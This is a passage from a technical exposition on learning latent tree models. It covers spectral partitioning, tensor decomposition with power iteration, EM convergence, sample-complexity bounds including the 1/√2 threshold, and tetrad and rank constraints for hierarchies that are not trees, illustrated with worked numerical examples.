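Closely related variables get similar values because the objective penalizes large differences between them. The solution is the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, D − S, where D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of S. The algorithm puts the variables with negative entries in one group and the rest in another.

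In the running example, the entries are 0.41 for A, 0.54 for B, −0.28 for C and −0.67 for D, so the split is AB against CD. Aizenbud and colleagues prove that, with exact affinities, a single edge of a binary tree separates the two groups. Cutting the graph where the total affinity is smallest has the same guarantee, but it often removes only one or two variables, so the remaining problem is almost as large.

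The algorithm keeps splitting groups until each contains no more than a chosen number of variables, and any other method can then build the small trees. To join two neighbouring subtrees, it must find the edge in each where the connection attaches. The block of affinities between the two groups has rank one, and its leading singular vector gives each variable's affinity with the attachment point, up to a common factor. If the attachment point is on edge e, every path between variables on opposite sides of e passes through it, so the affinities between the two sides must be proportional to products of the singular vector's entries. The algorithm computes the relative error in this condition for each edge and chooses the edge with the smallest error.

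Splitting the variables into groups saves the most time when the method used to build the small trees is slow. On simulated coalescent trees with 2,000 tips and 8,000 samples, RAxML, a widely used maximum-likelihood program, took over five and a half hours. Running it on groups of at most 128 variables and joining the results took about 21 minutes, with similar accuracy. Aizenbud and colleagues also report that neighbour joining became more accurate and about ten times faster when they used it this way.

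In a test with 2,048 tips and 1,000 samples, very small groups shortened the running time but lowered accuracy, because the joining step had less information about where to attach each subtree. A mistake in an early split is also serious, because no later step moves a variable between groups.

### From pairs to triples

In a discrete latent tree, the joint distributions of pairs of observed variables determine the structure but not all the probabilities, so spectral methods for learning structure are not enough to learn the full model.

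If half of the invented photographs show offices, and a computer mouse appears at the same rates as the desk and the monitor, 80% in offices and 10% elsewhere, then each object appears in 45% of the pictures and each pair in 32.5%. A different model gives exactly the same single and pair frequencies. In it, 36% of the pictures belong to the first type of scene, and each object appears in 91.7% of those and 18.75% of the others. The models differ in how often all three objects appear together, which is 25.65% of the pictures in the original and 28.2% in the alternative.

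Triples of observed variables are generally enough to recover the model, provided certain matrices are invertible. *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012) traces the method to a procedure by Jennrich from around 1970. Chang applied it to discrete Markov models in 1996, using tables of pairs and triples, and Mossel and Roch, among others, later extended it to other hidden variable models.

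To see how it works, let P be the table of joint probabilities for desk and monitor, and let Q be the part of the three-way table in which a mouse is present. With the value "present" first,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.325 & 0.125 \\ 0.125 & 0.425 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2565 & 0.0685 \\ 0.0685 & 0.0565 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the columns of A and B be the distributions of desk and monitor in each type of scene. Then P = A W Bᵀ, where W is the diagonal matrix of scene probabilities, and Q = A W R Bᵀ, where R is the diagonal matrix of the mouse's rates in each scene. Multiplying Q by the inverse of P removes W and B:

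$$QP^{-1} = A R A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.82 & -0.08 \\ 0.18 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.8 and 0.1, the probabilities that a mouse appears in each of the two types of scene. Its eigenvectors, scaled so that their entries sum to one, are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), the distributions of the desk variable in each type. The learner therefore recovers these conditional probabilities without scene labels.

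The calculation requires P to be invertible, so A and B must have full rank and no scene can have probability zero. The mouse's rates must also differ between scenes, since equal eigenvalues would leave the eigenvectors undetermined. When the observed variables have more values than the hidden one, one first projects the tables onto their k leading singular directions. Anandkumar and colleagues point out that rank conditions of this kind exclude some discrete models that are provably hard to learn. Kruskal's weaker condition can establish that triples determine the parameters even when these rank conditions fail, but it provides no procedure for computing the parameters.

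### The tensor method, step by step

Jennrich's procedure depends on one slice of the three-way table, here the one with a mouse present, and an unlucky choice can give eigenvalues that are close together. The tensor method uses the whole table at once. A tensor is an array of numbers that can have more than two indices, and the three-variable table is a tensor with three.

Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are independent given a hidden variable h with k states, and let w_r be the probability of state r. For simplicity, assume that all three have the same conditional average a_r in state r, as the three objects do. The moments are then

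$$M_2 = E[x_1\otimes x_2] = \sum_{r=1}^k w_r\,a_r\otimes a_r, \qquad M_3 = E[x_1\otimes x_2\otimes x_3] = \sum_{r=1}^k w_r\,a_r\otimes a_r\otimes a_r,$$

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The task is to find the separate terms of these sums.

If the conditional averages differ, a linear transformation can make them equal. Let C be the matrix of conditional averages of x3. Then E[x3x2ᵀ] = C W Bᵀ and E[x1x2ᵀ] = A W Bᵀ, so multiplying x1 by E[x3x2ᵀ] E[x1x2ᵀ]⁻¹ gives a variable with the same conditional averages as x3. The same approach works for x2. *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods* (2014) instead keeps the three variables separate and updates their estimates in turn.

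**Whitening.** The vectors a_r are generally not perpendicular, which makes them hard to separate. Write M2 = UΓUᵀ, where the columns of U are the k leading eigenvectors and Γ is the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues, and set W = UΓ^(−1/2). (From here on, W is this whitening matrix.) Then WᵀM2W is the identity matrix. If we define v_r = √w_r Wᵀa_r, this means that

$$\sum_{r=1}^k v_r\otimes v_r = I,$$

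and k vectors in k dimensions can satisfy this only if they have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Whitening also explains why pairs are insufficient: the identity matrix looks the same after any rotation, so the second moments cannot determine which perpendicular vectors are the right ones.

Applying W to all three sides of M3 gives

$$T = \sum_{r=1}^k \lambda_r\,v_r\otimes v_r\otimes v_r, \qquad \lambda_r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{w_r}}.$$

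**Power iteration.** Start with any vector v and repeatedly replace it with

$$T(I,v,v) = \sum_{r=1}^k \lambda_r\,(v_r\cdot v)^2\,v_r,$$

rescaled to length one. Each round squares the relative sizes of the products λ_r(v_r · v), so the largest soon dominates and v converges to the corresponding v_r. The algorithm then subtracts λ_r v_r ⊗ v_r ⊗ v_r from T, a step known as deflation, and starts again to find the next component.

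**Recovery.** The state's probability is w_r = 1/λ_r², and reversing the whitening gives a_r = λ_r UΓ^(1/2) v_r.

For the photographs, M2 is the matrix P above, with eigenvalues 0.510 and 0.240. Whitening turns the two distributions into the perpendicular vectors v₁ = (0.608, 0.794) and v₂ = (0.794, −0.608). Starting from (1, 0), the iteration proceeds as follows.

| Round | First entry | Second entry |
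|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.992 | −0.123 |
| 2 | 0.949 | −0.316 |
| 3 | 0.860 | −0.510 |
| 4 | 0.802 | −0.597 |
| 5 | 0.794 | −0.608 |

The corresponding λ is 1.414, so this type of scene has probability 1/1.414² = 0.5. Reversing the whitening gives (0.1, 0.9), the distribution of a desk outside offices. After deflation, the other component gives (0.8, 0.2). The order of the two states is necessarily arbitrary.

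A tensor estimated from samples usually has no exact decomposition into orthogonal components. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues handle this by restarting the iteration from many random vectors and keeping the best result. They prove that the errors left by deflation do not build up from one component to the next.

### When tensor estimates fail

Whitening divides by the square roots of the eigenvalues of M2, so a small eigenvalue magnifies sampling error. If each object appeared in 50% of office pictures and 40% of the rest, the two conditional distributions would be nearly equal, and the smaller eigenvalue would fall from 0.240 to 0.005. Because whitening applies to all three sides of M3, it could then magnify an error in M3 by a factor of about 2,900, up from 8.5. With 10,000 photographs, the estimated frequency of all three objects has a standard error of roughly 0.003. Multiplied by 2,900,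 an error of that size would be about 9, much larger than a λ of 1.4.

The whitening step may fail. The determinant of a two-by-two table of joint probabilities is the covariance of the two objects. In this example the covariance would be 0.0025, with a standard error of about the same size, so in roughly one sample in six the estimate from a single pair would be negative and no whitening matrix would exist.

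*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) explains that the procedure works only when the components are linearly independent. Conditional distributions can violate this condition even when they are not similar. For example, a variable with three values may have the conditional distributions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) given the three states of a hidden variable. The third is the average of the first two, so M2 has rank two and whitening cannot produce three perpendicular vectors.

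A hidden variable therefore cannot have more states than the observed vectors have entries. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) describes this limit as harmless for topic models, where the vocabulary is much larger than the number of topics, but severe for mixtures of Gaussians, which often have more components than dimensions. *Analyzing Tensor Power Method Dynamics in Overcomplete Regime* (2014) gives conditions under which power iteration still converges from a suitable starting point when there are more components than dimensions. If the components are only nearly perpendicular, the result is somewhat biased, because the iteration settles close to the true components but not exactly on them.

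Choosing k is part of checking the model, because a value that is too large or too small causes errors. If k is too large, the extra eigenvalue of M2 is zero apart from sampling error, and whitening magnifies that noise into a hidden state that does not exist. If k is too small, whitening maps the components into a space with fewer dimensions than components. They cannot all be orthogonal there, so the iteration may return a blend of several states.

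### Joining local estimates across a tree

In a larger tree with many hidden nodes, any three tips meet at just one hidden node and are independent given its state. One can therefore apply the tensor method to each hidden node, using one set of three tips that meet there.

Suppose all the variables in the four-variable tree are binary. Decomposing A, B and C gives their distributions for each state of h1, and decomposing A, C and D does the same for h2. If C equals one with probability 0.8 or 0.1, depending on h2, and with probability 0.59 or 0.31, depending on h1, the edge between the hidden nodes follows from

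$$0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.59 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.31,$$

so the first state of h2 has probability 0.7 in one state of h1 and 0.3 in the other. In matrix form, the learner multiplies the table of C given h1 by the inverse of the table of C given h2.

Separate decompositions can list the states of a hidden node in different orders. If A, B and D are also decomposed at h1, the result for D may have the two states of h1 swapped. Both triples contain A, so the learner reorders the states until the two estimates of A's distribution agree. *Scalable Latent Tree Model and its Application to Health Analytics* (Huang, Niranjan and colleagues, 2014) does this with a reference variable that all the triples at a hidden node share.

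They also align the states of different hidden nodes, using the square root of a product of estimated matrices. With two states, this formula is ambiguous because swapping the states twice restores their order, so the product is the identity matrix whether or not a swap has occurred. The alignment is optional, however, because reversing the order of h2's states in every table that involves h2 leaves the model unchanged.

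Huang and colleagues estimate the structure and the parameters together. Like Chow–Liu grouping, their algorithm begins with a minimum spanning tree, based on a distance that uses the k largest singular values. It then runs recursive grouping on all the neighbourhoods in parallel, whereas Chow–Liu grouping visits them in turn. Whenever it finds a pair of siblings, it decomposes a triple made up of the pair and either a third sibling or a nearby variable.

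The method then merges the independent results. In the running example, the spanning tree is B–A–C–D. The neighbourhood of A gives the path A–h1–C, while the neighbourhood of C gives A–h2–C. The merging rule keeps the hidden nodes next to each centre and connects the two sides, which produces A–h1–h2–C. Attaching B to h1 and D to h2 completes the tree. The proof that this works in general relies on each hidden node's surrogate, which is its nearest observed variable. A neighbourhood recovers the hidden nodes whose surrogate is its centre, so they belong at that end of the path.

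### Comparison with EM

EM, which alternates between inferring the hidden variables and refitting the edges, is still the usual way to fit the parameters of a latent tree. It uses information from all the observed variables at once, not just from triples, but the result can depend on the starting point. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues cite slow convergence and poor local maxima as its main weaknesses. Huang and colleagues agree and add that EM needs the tree's structure to be fixed before it can start. But their experiments compare their method's trees with hierarchical clustering, so they do not measure how much better tensor estimates are than EM in practice.

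Tensor methods and EM work well together. Tensor methods need no initial guess, but they discard some of the information in the data, and sampling error can make an estimated probability negative. After correcting any impossible values, one can use the estimates as the starting point for EM. Theory suggests this should work well, since Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues note that a single Newton step on the likelihood, starting from a moment-based estimate, is often enough to reach the best possible accuracy for large samples.

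EM has stronger theoretical support for Gaussian latent trees than its reputation suggests. In *EM's Convergence in Gaussian Latent Tree Models*, Dagan, Daskalakis and Kandiros (2022) studied trees with a known structure, a single number at each node and a positive correlation on every edge. They first assumed unlimited data and one hidden variable.

In that case, the first step of EM estimates the hidden variable as a weighted sum of the observed ones. The weight of variable i, when all variances are one, is

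$$\lambda_i = \frac{\rho_i/(1-\rho_i^2)}{1+\sum_j \rho_j^2/(1-\rho_j^2)},$$

where ρ_i is the current estimate of its correlation with the hidden variable. (These λ are unrelated to those of the tensor method.) The second step recomputes each correlation, allowing for the uncertainty that remains about the hidden variable. For A, B and C in the running example, the true correlations with h1 are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.54. Starting from 0.5 for all three, one round gives 0.67, 0.66 and 0.58, and three rounds give 0.81, 0.78 and 0.59.

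Dagan and colleagues prove that EM's estimates converge to the true values from any starting point strictly between zero and one. EM would stay at certain other points if it started there: one where all the correlations are zero, and others where the hidden variable is a copy of an observed one. Copying A, for example, gives correlations of 1, 0.72 and 0.486. With finite data, EM comes within any chosen distance of the true values, given enough samples and iterations.

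The proof that no other stopping points exist turns the equations for them into a set of quadratic ones. For positive numbers u_i, the values of

$$u_i\sum_{j\neq i}u_j$$

for every i determine all the u_i. With three variables this is easy to check, because the three values give the products u₁u₂, u₁u₃ and u₂u₃, from which each u_i follows, just as three correlations determine three edge strengths. For more variables, suppose that two different solutions existed. Each quadratic would take the same value at both ends of the line between them, so its slope along the line would be zero at the midpoint. The matrix of derivatives would then be singular there, but Dagan and colleagues show that it never is when all the u_i are positive.

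For trees with several hidden variables, the paper proves less. The true parameters are still the only stationary point of the likelihood at which every edge correlation is strictly between zero and one, so if EM stops at such a point, it has found them. However, the paper does not prove that EM avoids the points where some edge has a correlation of zero or one, so the running example with both its hidden variables has no guarantee of convergence.

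The result for several hidden variables also assumes that the observed distribution is known exactly and that the data come from the given tree. It does not conflict with the several maxima that Zwiernik and Smith found, because their variables were binary and their correlations violated the tree's constraints. With a Gaussian tree, an analyst can run EM from several starting points inside the permitted range and distrust any solution with an edge correlation close to zero or one. This check is weaker for discrete trees, where a tensor estimate is a more useful starting point.

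## How many samples are needed

The methods described so far recover the tree when the observed distribution is known exactly. When the learner has only samples, the number needed depends on the goal. The learner may want the exact tree, with every hidden node in its place, or only a model whose distribution over the observed variables is close to the true one, regardless of its tree. The usual measure of closeness is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

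Recovering the exact tree can take far more samples than learning a distribution that predicts well. Consider a binary version of the running example, in which all six variables are −1 or 1 with equal probability and the edges have the same correlations as before, except that the correlation between h1 and h2 rises from 0.6 to 0.98. A learner that merges h1 and h2 into one hidden variable, and keeps the four outer edges, gets a star, which is the wrong tree. But the total variation distance between the learned and true distributions of the observed variables is 0.008, so no event's probability is wrong by more than 0.8 percentage points. A tetrad test would need about 3,000 samples for the difference to reach two standard errors. At a correlation of 0.999 it would need about a million, while the distance falls to 0.0004. Exact recovery is therefore hardest when a mistake has the least effect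 on prediction, though the mistake still matters to anyone who wants to know whether there are one or two hidden variables.

### Trees with hidden nodes close to the data

For exact recovery, the most favourable result comes from Choi and colleagues. Suppose the effective depth stays bounded as the number of observed variables m grows. With suitable choices of cutoff and tolerance, recursive grouping then finds the exact tree with probability at least 1 − η if

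$$n > C\log\frac{m}{\sqrt[3]{\eta}}.$$

The logarithm and the cube root come from adding up failure probabilities. There are at most m³ differences Φ to compare, and the probability that a given one is badly wrong falls exponentially with n. The total probability of failure is then at most about m³e^{−cn}, and setting this equal to η and solving for n gives the formula. At a failure probability of 5%, going from 80 variables to 80,000 multiplies the required sample by only 2.3. Chow–Liu grouping has the same logarithmic rate. Recovery of the full distribution also has this rate if the variables are Gaussian or symmetric discrete.

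The constant C contains all the other factors that affect the bound, including edge strength and effective depth. The theorem covers hidden Markov models, where every hidden node has an observed neighbour, but not a balanced binary tree with only its tips observed, because the distance from the root to the nearest tip grows with the logarithm of m.

### Errors that grow from round to round

Zhang and Tan dropped the assumption about effective depth and worked out how the sample size depends on the tree. Their bounds cover vectors and corrupted data. For single-number variables with variance one and no corruption, the bound for recursive grouping is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

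$$\frac{e^{2d_{\max}}}{d_{\min}^2}\left(\frac92\right)^{2L}\log\frac{m^3}{\eta},$$

where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest distances between any two nodes, hidden ones included, and L is the number of rounds.

The first factor comes from the error in a single estimated distance, which is about e^d/√n for a long distance d. Keeping that error below a fraction of the shortest edge requires n to be of order e^{2d_max}/d_min². The second factor arises because errors accumulate from one layer of hidden nodes to the next. To keep the error in one layer within a given limit, the proof requires errors in the layer below to be at most 2/9 of that limit. Since the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, each extra layer multiplies the bound by 20.25.

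For a hidden Markov model with 80 observed variables, which takes 39 rounds, the second factor is about 10⁵¹. This factor is part of an upper bound, so the number of samples actually needed may be smaller. Zhang and Tan do not claim that their analysis is the best possible, and they suggest that treating the errors more carefully could reduce the exponential growth. Choi and colleagues' theorem gives logarithmic growth for the same algorithm on the same model. The two results are compatible because both are upper bounds, but recursive grouping did poorly on long chains in simulations, so errors do accumulate in practice.

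Starting from a Chow–Liu tree reduces this problem. The bound has the same form, but L is now the largest number of rounds within any one neighbourhood of the spanning tree. The table gives the approximate number of rounds when the distances are accurate. A double binary tree is two balanced binary trees joined by an edge between their roots.

| Tree | Recursive grouping | With a Chow–Liu start |
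|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | half the diameter | 1 |
| Full tree, at least three children per node | half the diameter | 2 |
| Double binary tree | half the diameter | a quarter of the diameter |
| Double star | 1 | 1 |

On the double binary tree, the second factor still grows exponentially with the diameter, but the diameter is only about twice the base-2 logarithm of m. The factor is therefore of order m^4.3 for recursive grouping and m^2.2 with the Chow–Liu start.

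Starting from a Chow–Liu tree adds a 1/Δ² term to the bound, because the spanning tree has to be correct. Here Δ is the smallest contrastive distance of any hidden node. Zhang and Tan's comparison of tree shapes gives both algorithms the same rate on a double star, but it treats Δ as fixed. In the double star from the earlier simulations, Δ is typically about 0.02, so 1/Δ² is 2,500, while 1/d_min² is only about 20. This is consistent with recursive grouping performing better on that tree.

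### Neighbour joining on long chains

Atteson's guarantee for neighbour joining limits only the errors in the observed distances, so Zhang and Tan's bound has no factor for rounds:

$$\frac{e^{2d_{\max}}}{d_{\min}^2}\log\frac{m^2}{\eta}.$$

On a hidden Markov model, the number of samples one method needs is listed as growing only with the logarithm of the diameter, the same rate as for Chow–Liu grouping. Yet Choi and colleagues report that neighbour joining needs more than polynomially many samples on these models.

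The explanation is that Zhang and Tan put e^{2d_max} in a separate factor and compare only what remains, with d_max and d_min held fixed. A chain cannot keep growing under those conditions, because a path of k edges has length at least k times d_min, so the diameter in edges cannot exceed d_max/d_min. If each edge keeps its length, d_max grows in proportion to the chain and the separate factor grows exponentially, which agrees with the older finding. If the total length stays fixed, the edges must shrink, and 1/d_min² grows at least as fast as the square of the diameter.

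Zhang and Tan's test chain has 80 edges of length 0.24, so d_max is 19.2. For the three-dimensional variables they simulated, the factor is e^{2d_max/3}, or about 360,000. For one-dimensional variables with the same distances, it would be about 5 × 10¹⁶.

Their bound for Chow–Liu grouping also contains this factor, so the factor cannot explain why that method does so much better than neighbour joining on chains. As in the earlier simulations, a more likely reason is that neighbour joining uses long distances. Chow–Liu grouping only needs its estimates of those distances to be large, even if they are inaccurate. The proof still limits the error of every distance, which makes the bound looser than it needs to be.

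The simulations on the test chain support this reading. Zhang and Tan added constant-size errors to 100 entries and ran versions of the algorithms that use the truncated inner product. The average Robinson–Foulds distances below are derived from the standard deviations they report over 100 runs.

| Method | 1,000 samples | 2,000 samples | 20,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow–Liu grouping | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
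| Spectral neighbour joining | 43 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Recursive grouping | 88 | 80 | 28 |
| Neighbour joining | 127 | 113 | 47 |

Zhang and Tan add that the parameters of this test favour Chow–Liu grouping, and that neighbour joining can do better when the shortest and longest distances are both very small. In the table, Chow–Liu grouping also needed fewer samples than spectral neighbour joining on a long tree, but the test covered only one chain with one kind of corruption.

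Spectral neighbour joining has by far the worst bound of the four in its dependence on d_max. For single-number variables, the exponential factor is

$$e^{2d_{\max}\left(\log_2(m/2)+2\right)},$$

and yet the method came a close second. The likely culprit is again the choice of distance. In Jaffe and colleagues' original guarantee, the relevant quantity is the weakest single edge. Zhang and Tan put the largest distance in the whole tree in its place, which on the test chain means 19.2 instead of 0.24.

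### A limit for every algorithm

Upper bounds leave open whether a cleverer algorithm could manage with less data. Zhang and Tan also proved a lower bound that applies to any method. To recover every Gaussian tree in their class with an error probability below δ, a learner needs, for single-number variables and large m and d_max, a sample of at least order

$$(1-\delta)\max\left\{e^{d_{\max}/\lfloor\log_3 m\rfloor}\log m,\;\; e^{2d_{\max}/3}\right\}.$$

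The proof applies Fano's inequality to a set of M trees with very similar observed distributions. To identify the right tree, the learner needs information of order log M, and each sample provides only a little because the distributions are so similar.

The number of samples must therefore grow with the logarithm of m and exponentially with the largest distance, d_max. The exponent in the lower bound is only a third of that in the upper bounds. When d_max is 3, e^{2d_max/3} is 7.4, while e^{2d_max} is 403. The lower bound also applies to the hardest tree in the class. A long chain of strong edges can have the same d_max and be much easier to learn, so the bound does not conflict with logarithmic growth for hidden Markov models.

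### The cost of depth

Balanced trees are harder to learn than chains because their upper hidden nodes are far from every observed variable. Suppose every edge of a balanced binary tree has correlation 0.7 and only the tips are observed. Two tips whose paths meet five levels up are ten edges apart, so their correlation is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. If the paths meet ten levels up, the correlation is 0.7²⁰, or 0.0008. The standard error of a weak correlation is about 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.028 takes about 1,250 samples, and reducing it to 0.0008 takes about 1.6 million. Detecting these correlations reliably takes several times more samples.

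But a learner who has already built the lower parts of the tree does not have to compare single tips. It can average all the tips below one hidden node, average those below another, and correlate the two averages. Let θ be the correlation on every edge and set x = 2θ². The squared correlation between a hidden node and the average of the 2^h tips that lie h levels below it is

$$\frac{x^h}{1+\tfrac12\left(x+x^2+\dots+x^h\right)}.$$

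The numerator combines the number of tips with how strongly each is linked to the hidden node. The denominator accounts for the correlation among the tips, which makes them partly redundant.

| Paths meet | Correlation of two tips | Samples | Correlation of two averages | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levels up | 0.028 | 1,250 | 0.156 | 41 |
| 10 levels up | 0.0008 | 1.6 million | 0.081 | 154 |

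The averages in the table are taken over the tips below each of the two children of the meeting point. At ten levels, averaging 512 tips on each side reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about 10,000.

### The threshold at 1/√2

Averaging works at any depth if x = 2θ² is above one, which means θ is above 1/√2, about 0.7071. Each level doubles the number of tips but multiplies each tip's squared correlation with the top by θ², and at x = 1 the two effects cancel. If x is above one, the numerator and denominator grow together, and the squared correlation approaches 2 − 1/θ² as the tree gets taller. For θ = 0.8 this limit is 0.44. If x is below one, the numerator shrinks towards zero while the denominator stays bounded, so the squared correlation approaches zero.

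For symmetric binary variables, this threshold also governs how many samples are needed to learn the tree. In the biologists' version of the model, a correlation of 1/√2 means that the value flips along an edge with probability about 15%. Steel conjectured that when all flip probabilities are below this level and bounded away from zero, a number of samples proportional to log m is enough to recover the tree. Mossel proved this for balanced trees. He also showed that when all flip probabilities are above the threshold, the number of samples must grow at least as fast as some power of m, because the part of the tree near the root is almost independent of the tips.

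Daskalakis, Mossel and Roch (2018), in *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice*, extended the positive result to binary trees of any shape. With failure probability δ, their polynomial-time algorithm needs a sample of order

$$\frac{c}{\min\{\Delta^2,f^2\}}\left(\log m+\log\frac1\delta\right),$$

where f is the length of the shortest edge and c depends on the longest. Here Δ is a step size, because the proof requires every edge length to be a multiple of some small number. Real edges have no reason to satisfy this condition, which Daskalakis and colleagues introduced for technical reasons.

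Their algorithm alternates between estimating hidden values and using them to extend the tree. A plain majority vote of the tips estimates a hidden value poorly when edges differ in strength, because a large group of weakly connected tips can outvote a small group of strongly connected ones. Weighting the votes would help, but the learner does not know the edge strengths in advance. The algorithm instead takes a majority vote over a few levels at a time and treats the results as data for the next few levels. Above the threshold, one can choose the number of levels so that, for a suitable q below one half, if the inputs are wrong with probability at most q, the result is too, which keeps errors from building up. In unbalanced trees, the algorithm must also keep the subtrees it has built from overlapping, or the estimates would not be conditionally independent.

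*Phase transition in the sample complexity of likelihood-based phylogeny inference* proves that maximum likelihood also needs only logarithmically many samples on the favourable side of the threshold. For the four-letter Jukes–Cantor model, Daskalakis and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows logarithmically under the same condition on θ, but they could only cite a conjecture that the threshold is exact.

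The edges in the example above have a correlation of 0.7, just below the threshold. With 1,024 tips this hardly matters, since raising the correlation to 0.71 would lower the last figure in the table only from 154 to 110. The threshold describes how the number of samples needed grows as the tree gets larger, so a correlation slightly below it does not rule out learning a tree of moderate size. The threshold also matters little for chains, where no hidden node is far from the data.

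### Graphs with long cycles

Some of these results survive when the graph is only locally a tree, meaning that it has cycles but they are all long. If correlations die out quickly with distance, the influence that travels the long way around a cycle is negligible, and distances between nearby variables are still nearly additive. Anandkumar and Valluvan (2013), in *Learning Loopy Graphical Models with Latent Variables*, gave a method for such graphs. For binary variables, the number of samples it needs is of order

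$$\theta_{\min}^{-\delta\eta(\eta+1)-2}\,\log m,$$

where θ_min is now the strength of the weakest edge in the model's exponential form, δ is the depth of the hidden nodes, and η depends on the range of the node and edge strengths. If η is 1, the exponent is −(2δ + 2). With θ_min = 0.3, the first factor is then about 120 at depth one and about 15,000 at depth three. Growth with the number of variables is still logarithmic, but depth is as expensive as it is in trees.

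### Learning a distribution that is close enough

A learner who needs only a distribution close to the true one can ignore edges too weak, or hidden nodes too similar, to affect it. *Learning and Testing Latent-Tree Ising Models Efficiently* (Choo, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) gives polynomial-time algorithms for this goal, with no restriction on edge strengths. The model is symmetric and binary, and only the tips are observed.

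In this model, pairwise correlations determine the whole observed distribution. For the binary version of the running example,

$$p(a,b,c,d)=\frac1{16}\Big(1+\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\,x_ix_j+\rho_{AB}\,\rho_{CD}\,abcd\Big),$$

where the sum covers all six pairs, x_i and x_j are the values of the two variables, and each value is −1 or 1. The last term pairs the variables so that their paths share no edge. Larger trees need a term for every even-sized group of tips, paired in the same way. With the original edge correlations, the probability that all four variables equal 1 is 0.277.

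Choo and colleagues prove that small errors in the correlations cause only small errors in the distribution. If two models have the same tree and every pairwise correlation differs by at most ε′, the total variation distance between them is at most 2m²ε′. If the trees differ, the bound is of order Dm⁵ε′, where D is the smaller of the two trees' diameters. An earlier bound by Bresler and Karzand was m2^mε′. For 20 variables, that is about 21 million times ε′, compared with 800 times ε′ for the new same-tree bound.

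If the tree is known, it is enough to estimate all the correlations to within ε′ = ε/(2m²) for a final error of ε. This takes about log(m/δ)/ε′² samples, where δ is the probability of failure, or m⁴/ε² up to constants and the logarithm. A linear program can then find edge strengths that match the estimated correlations. If the tree is unknown, the algorithm also has to find a tree whose correlations are all close to the estimates, and the bound is much larger.

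| Setting | Samples, up to constants and logarithms | For m = 20, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time, known tree | m⁴/ε² | 16 million |
| Polynomial time, unknown tree | m¹⁴/ε⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Unlimited computing time, either case | m/ε² | 2,000 |

The number of samples in the last row is both sufficient and necessary. Choo and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm could come close to it, or whether fast computation necessarily requires more data. Their bound for unknown trees is still a great improvement on the only earlier polynomial-time method they know of that also allows arbitrary edge strengths. That method, published by Cryan and colleagues in 2001, needs at least m⁸⁹/ε¹⁸ samples according to its proof, although it covers binary variables that are not symmetric.

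The symmetry assumption excludes many data sets. In the invented photographs, for example, a desk appears in 45% of the pictures, while symmetry would require 50%. The restriction to two values matters because Mossel and Roch showed in 2005 that learning a close distribution is computationally intractable in general when variables can have more values, even on a tree.

The formulas are more useful for showing how the required sample size scales than for calculating it. With a known tree, halving the permitted error quadruples the sample size, and that rate is the best possible. The bound in the second row has to cover the worst possible tree, and its proof is loose at several steps, so a large value for 20 variables does not mean the task is hopeless. A model can have a small total variation distance and still have the wrong hidden variables, as in the star with merged hidden nodes. All the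 guarantees also assume that the data come from a tree. An analyst planning a study can learn more by simulating data from a plausible tree at the intended sample size and counting how often the chosen algorithm recovers that tree.

More recent papers address related questions. *Learning latent tree models with small query complexity* (2024) studies how many pairwise distances a learner has to look up, which matters when m is so large that the whole table takes a long time to compute. *Estimating Ising Models in Total Variation Distance* (2025) studies binary models on more general graphs and cites Choo and colleagues' result for latent trees. *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (2026) studies how to calculate the total variation distance between two binary models on the same latent tree, including models whose variables favour one value. Like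 the likelihood, this distance does not split into one term per edge when some variables are hidden, so the method works up from the tips, combining the information needed from each subtree. This calculation could help in simulations, where the true model is known and can be compared with the learned one.

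## Hierarchies that are not trees: tetrad and rank constraints

Every method so far allows each variable at most one parent, but in many plausible hierarchies some variables have more. For example, an answer to a question about sleep may depend on both anxiety and physical health, and each of those may have several deeper causes. When variables can have multiple parents, distances no longer add along a single path, and most of the earlier algorithms stop working. The tetrad constraint can still be used, as can its generalisation to larger blocks of the covariance matrix.

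### A variable with two hidden parents

Suppose that B in the running example depends on both hidden variables, so that it equals 0.5 times h1 plus 0.4 times h2 plus independent noise. Its correlation is then 0.74 with h1 and 0.70 with h2. Suppose also that h1 has the extra child E from an earlier example, whose correlation with h1 is 0.7. The graph is no longer a tree, because B is connected to h2 both directly and through h1.

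Even so, a tree can reproduce all ten correlations among A, B, C, D and E exactly. This tree has a third hidden node between h1 and h2, which has a correlation of about 0.80 with h1 and 0.75 with h2. B is a child of this third node and has a correlation of 0.93 with it. A learner who assumes a tree would therefore fit the correlations perfectly but infer a hidden variable that does not exist.

The problem appears when a second variable has two parents. Let G be 0.4 times h1 plus 0.5 times h2 plus noise, with variance one. The three products for A, B, C and G are then all different.

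| Pairs | Product of correlations |
|---|---|
| AB and CG | 0.666 × 0.666 = 0.444 |
| AG and BC | 0.630 × 0.630 = 0.397 |
| AC and BG | 0.486 × 0.646 = 0.314 |

In any tree at least two of these products are equal, so no tree fits. A tree-learning algorithm would still return one, and more data would not correct the error.

### Counting separating variables with rank

When k hidden variables account for all the dependence between two groups of observed variables, the matrix of covariances between the groups has rank at most k, for the same reason as in the spectral quartet test.

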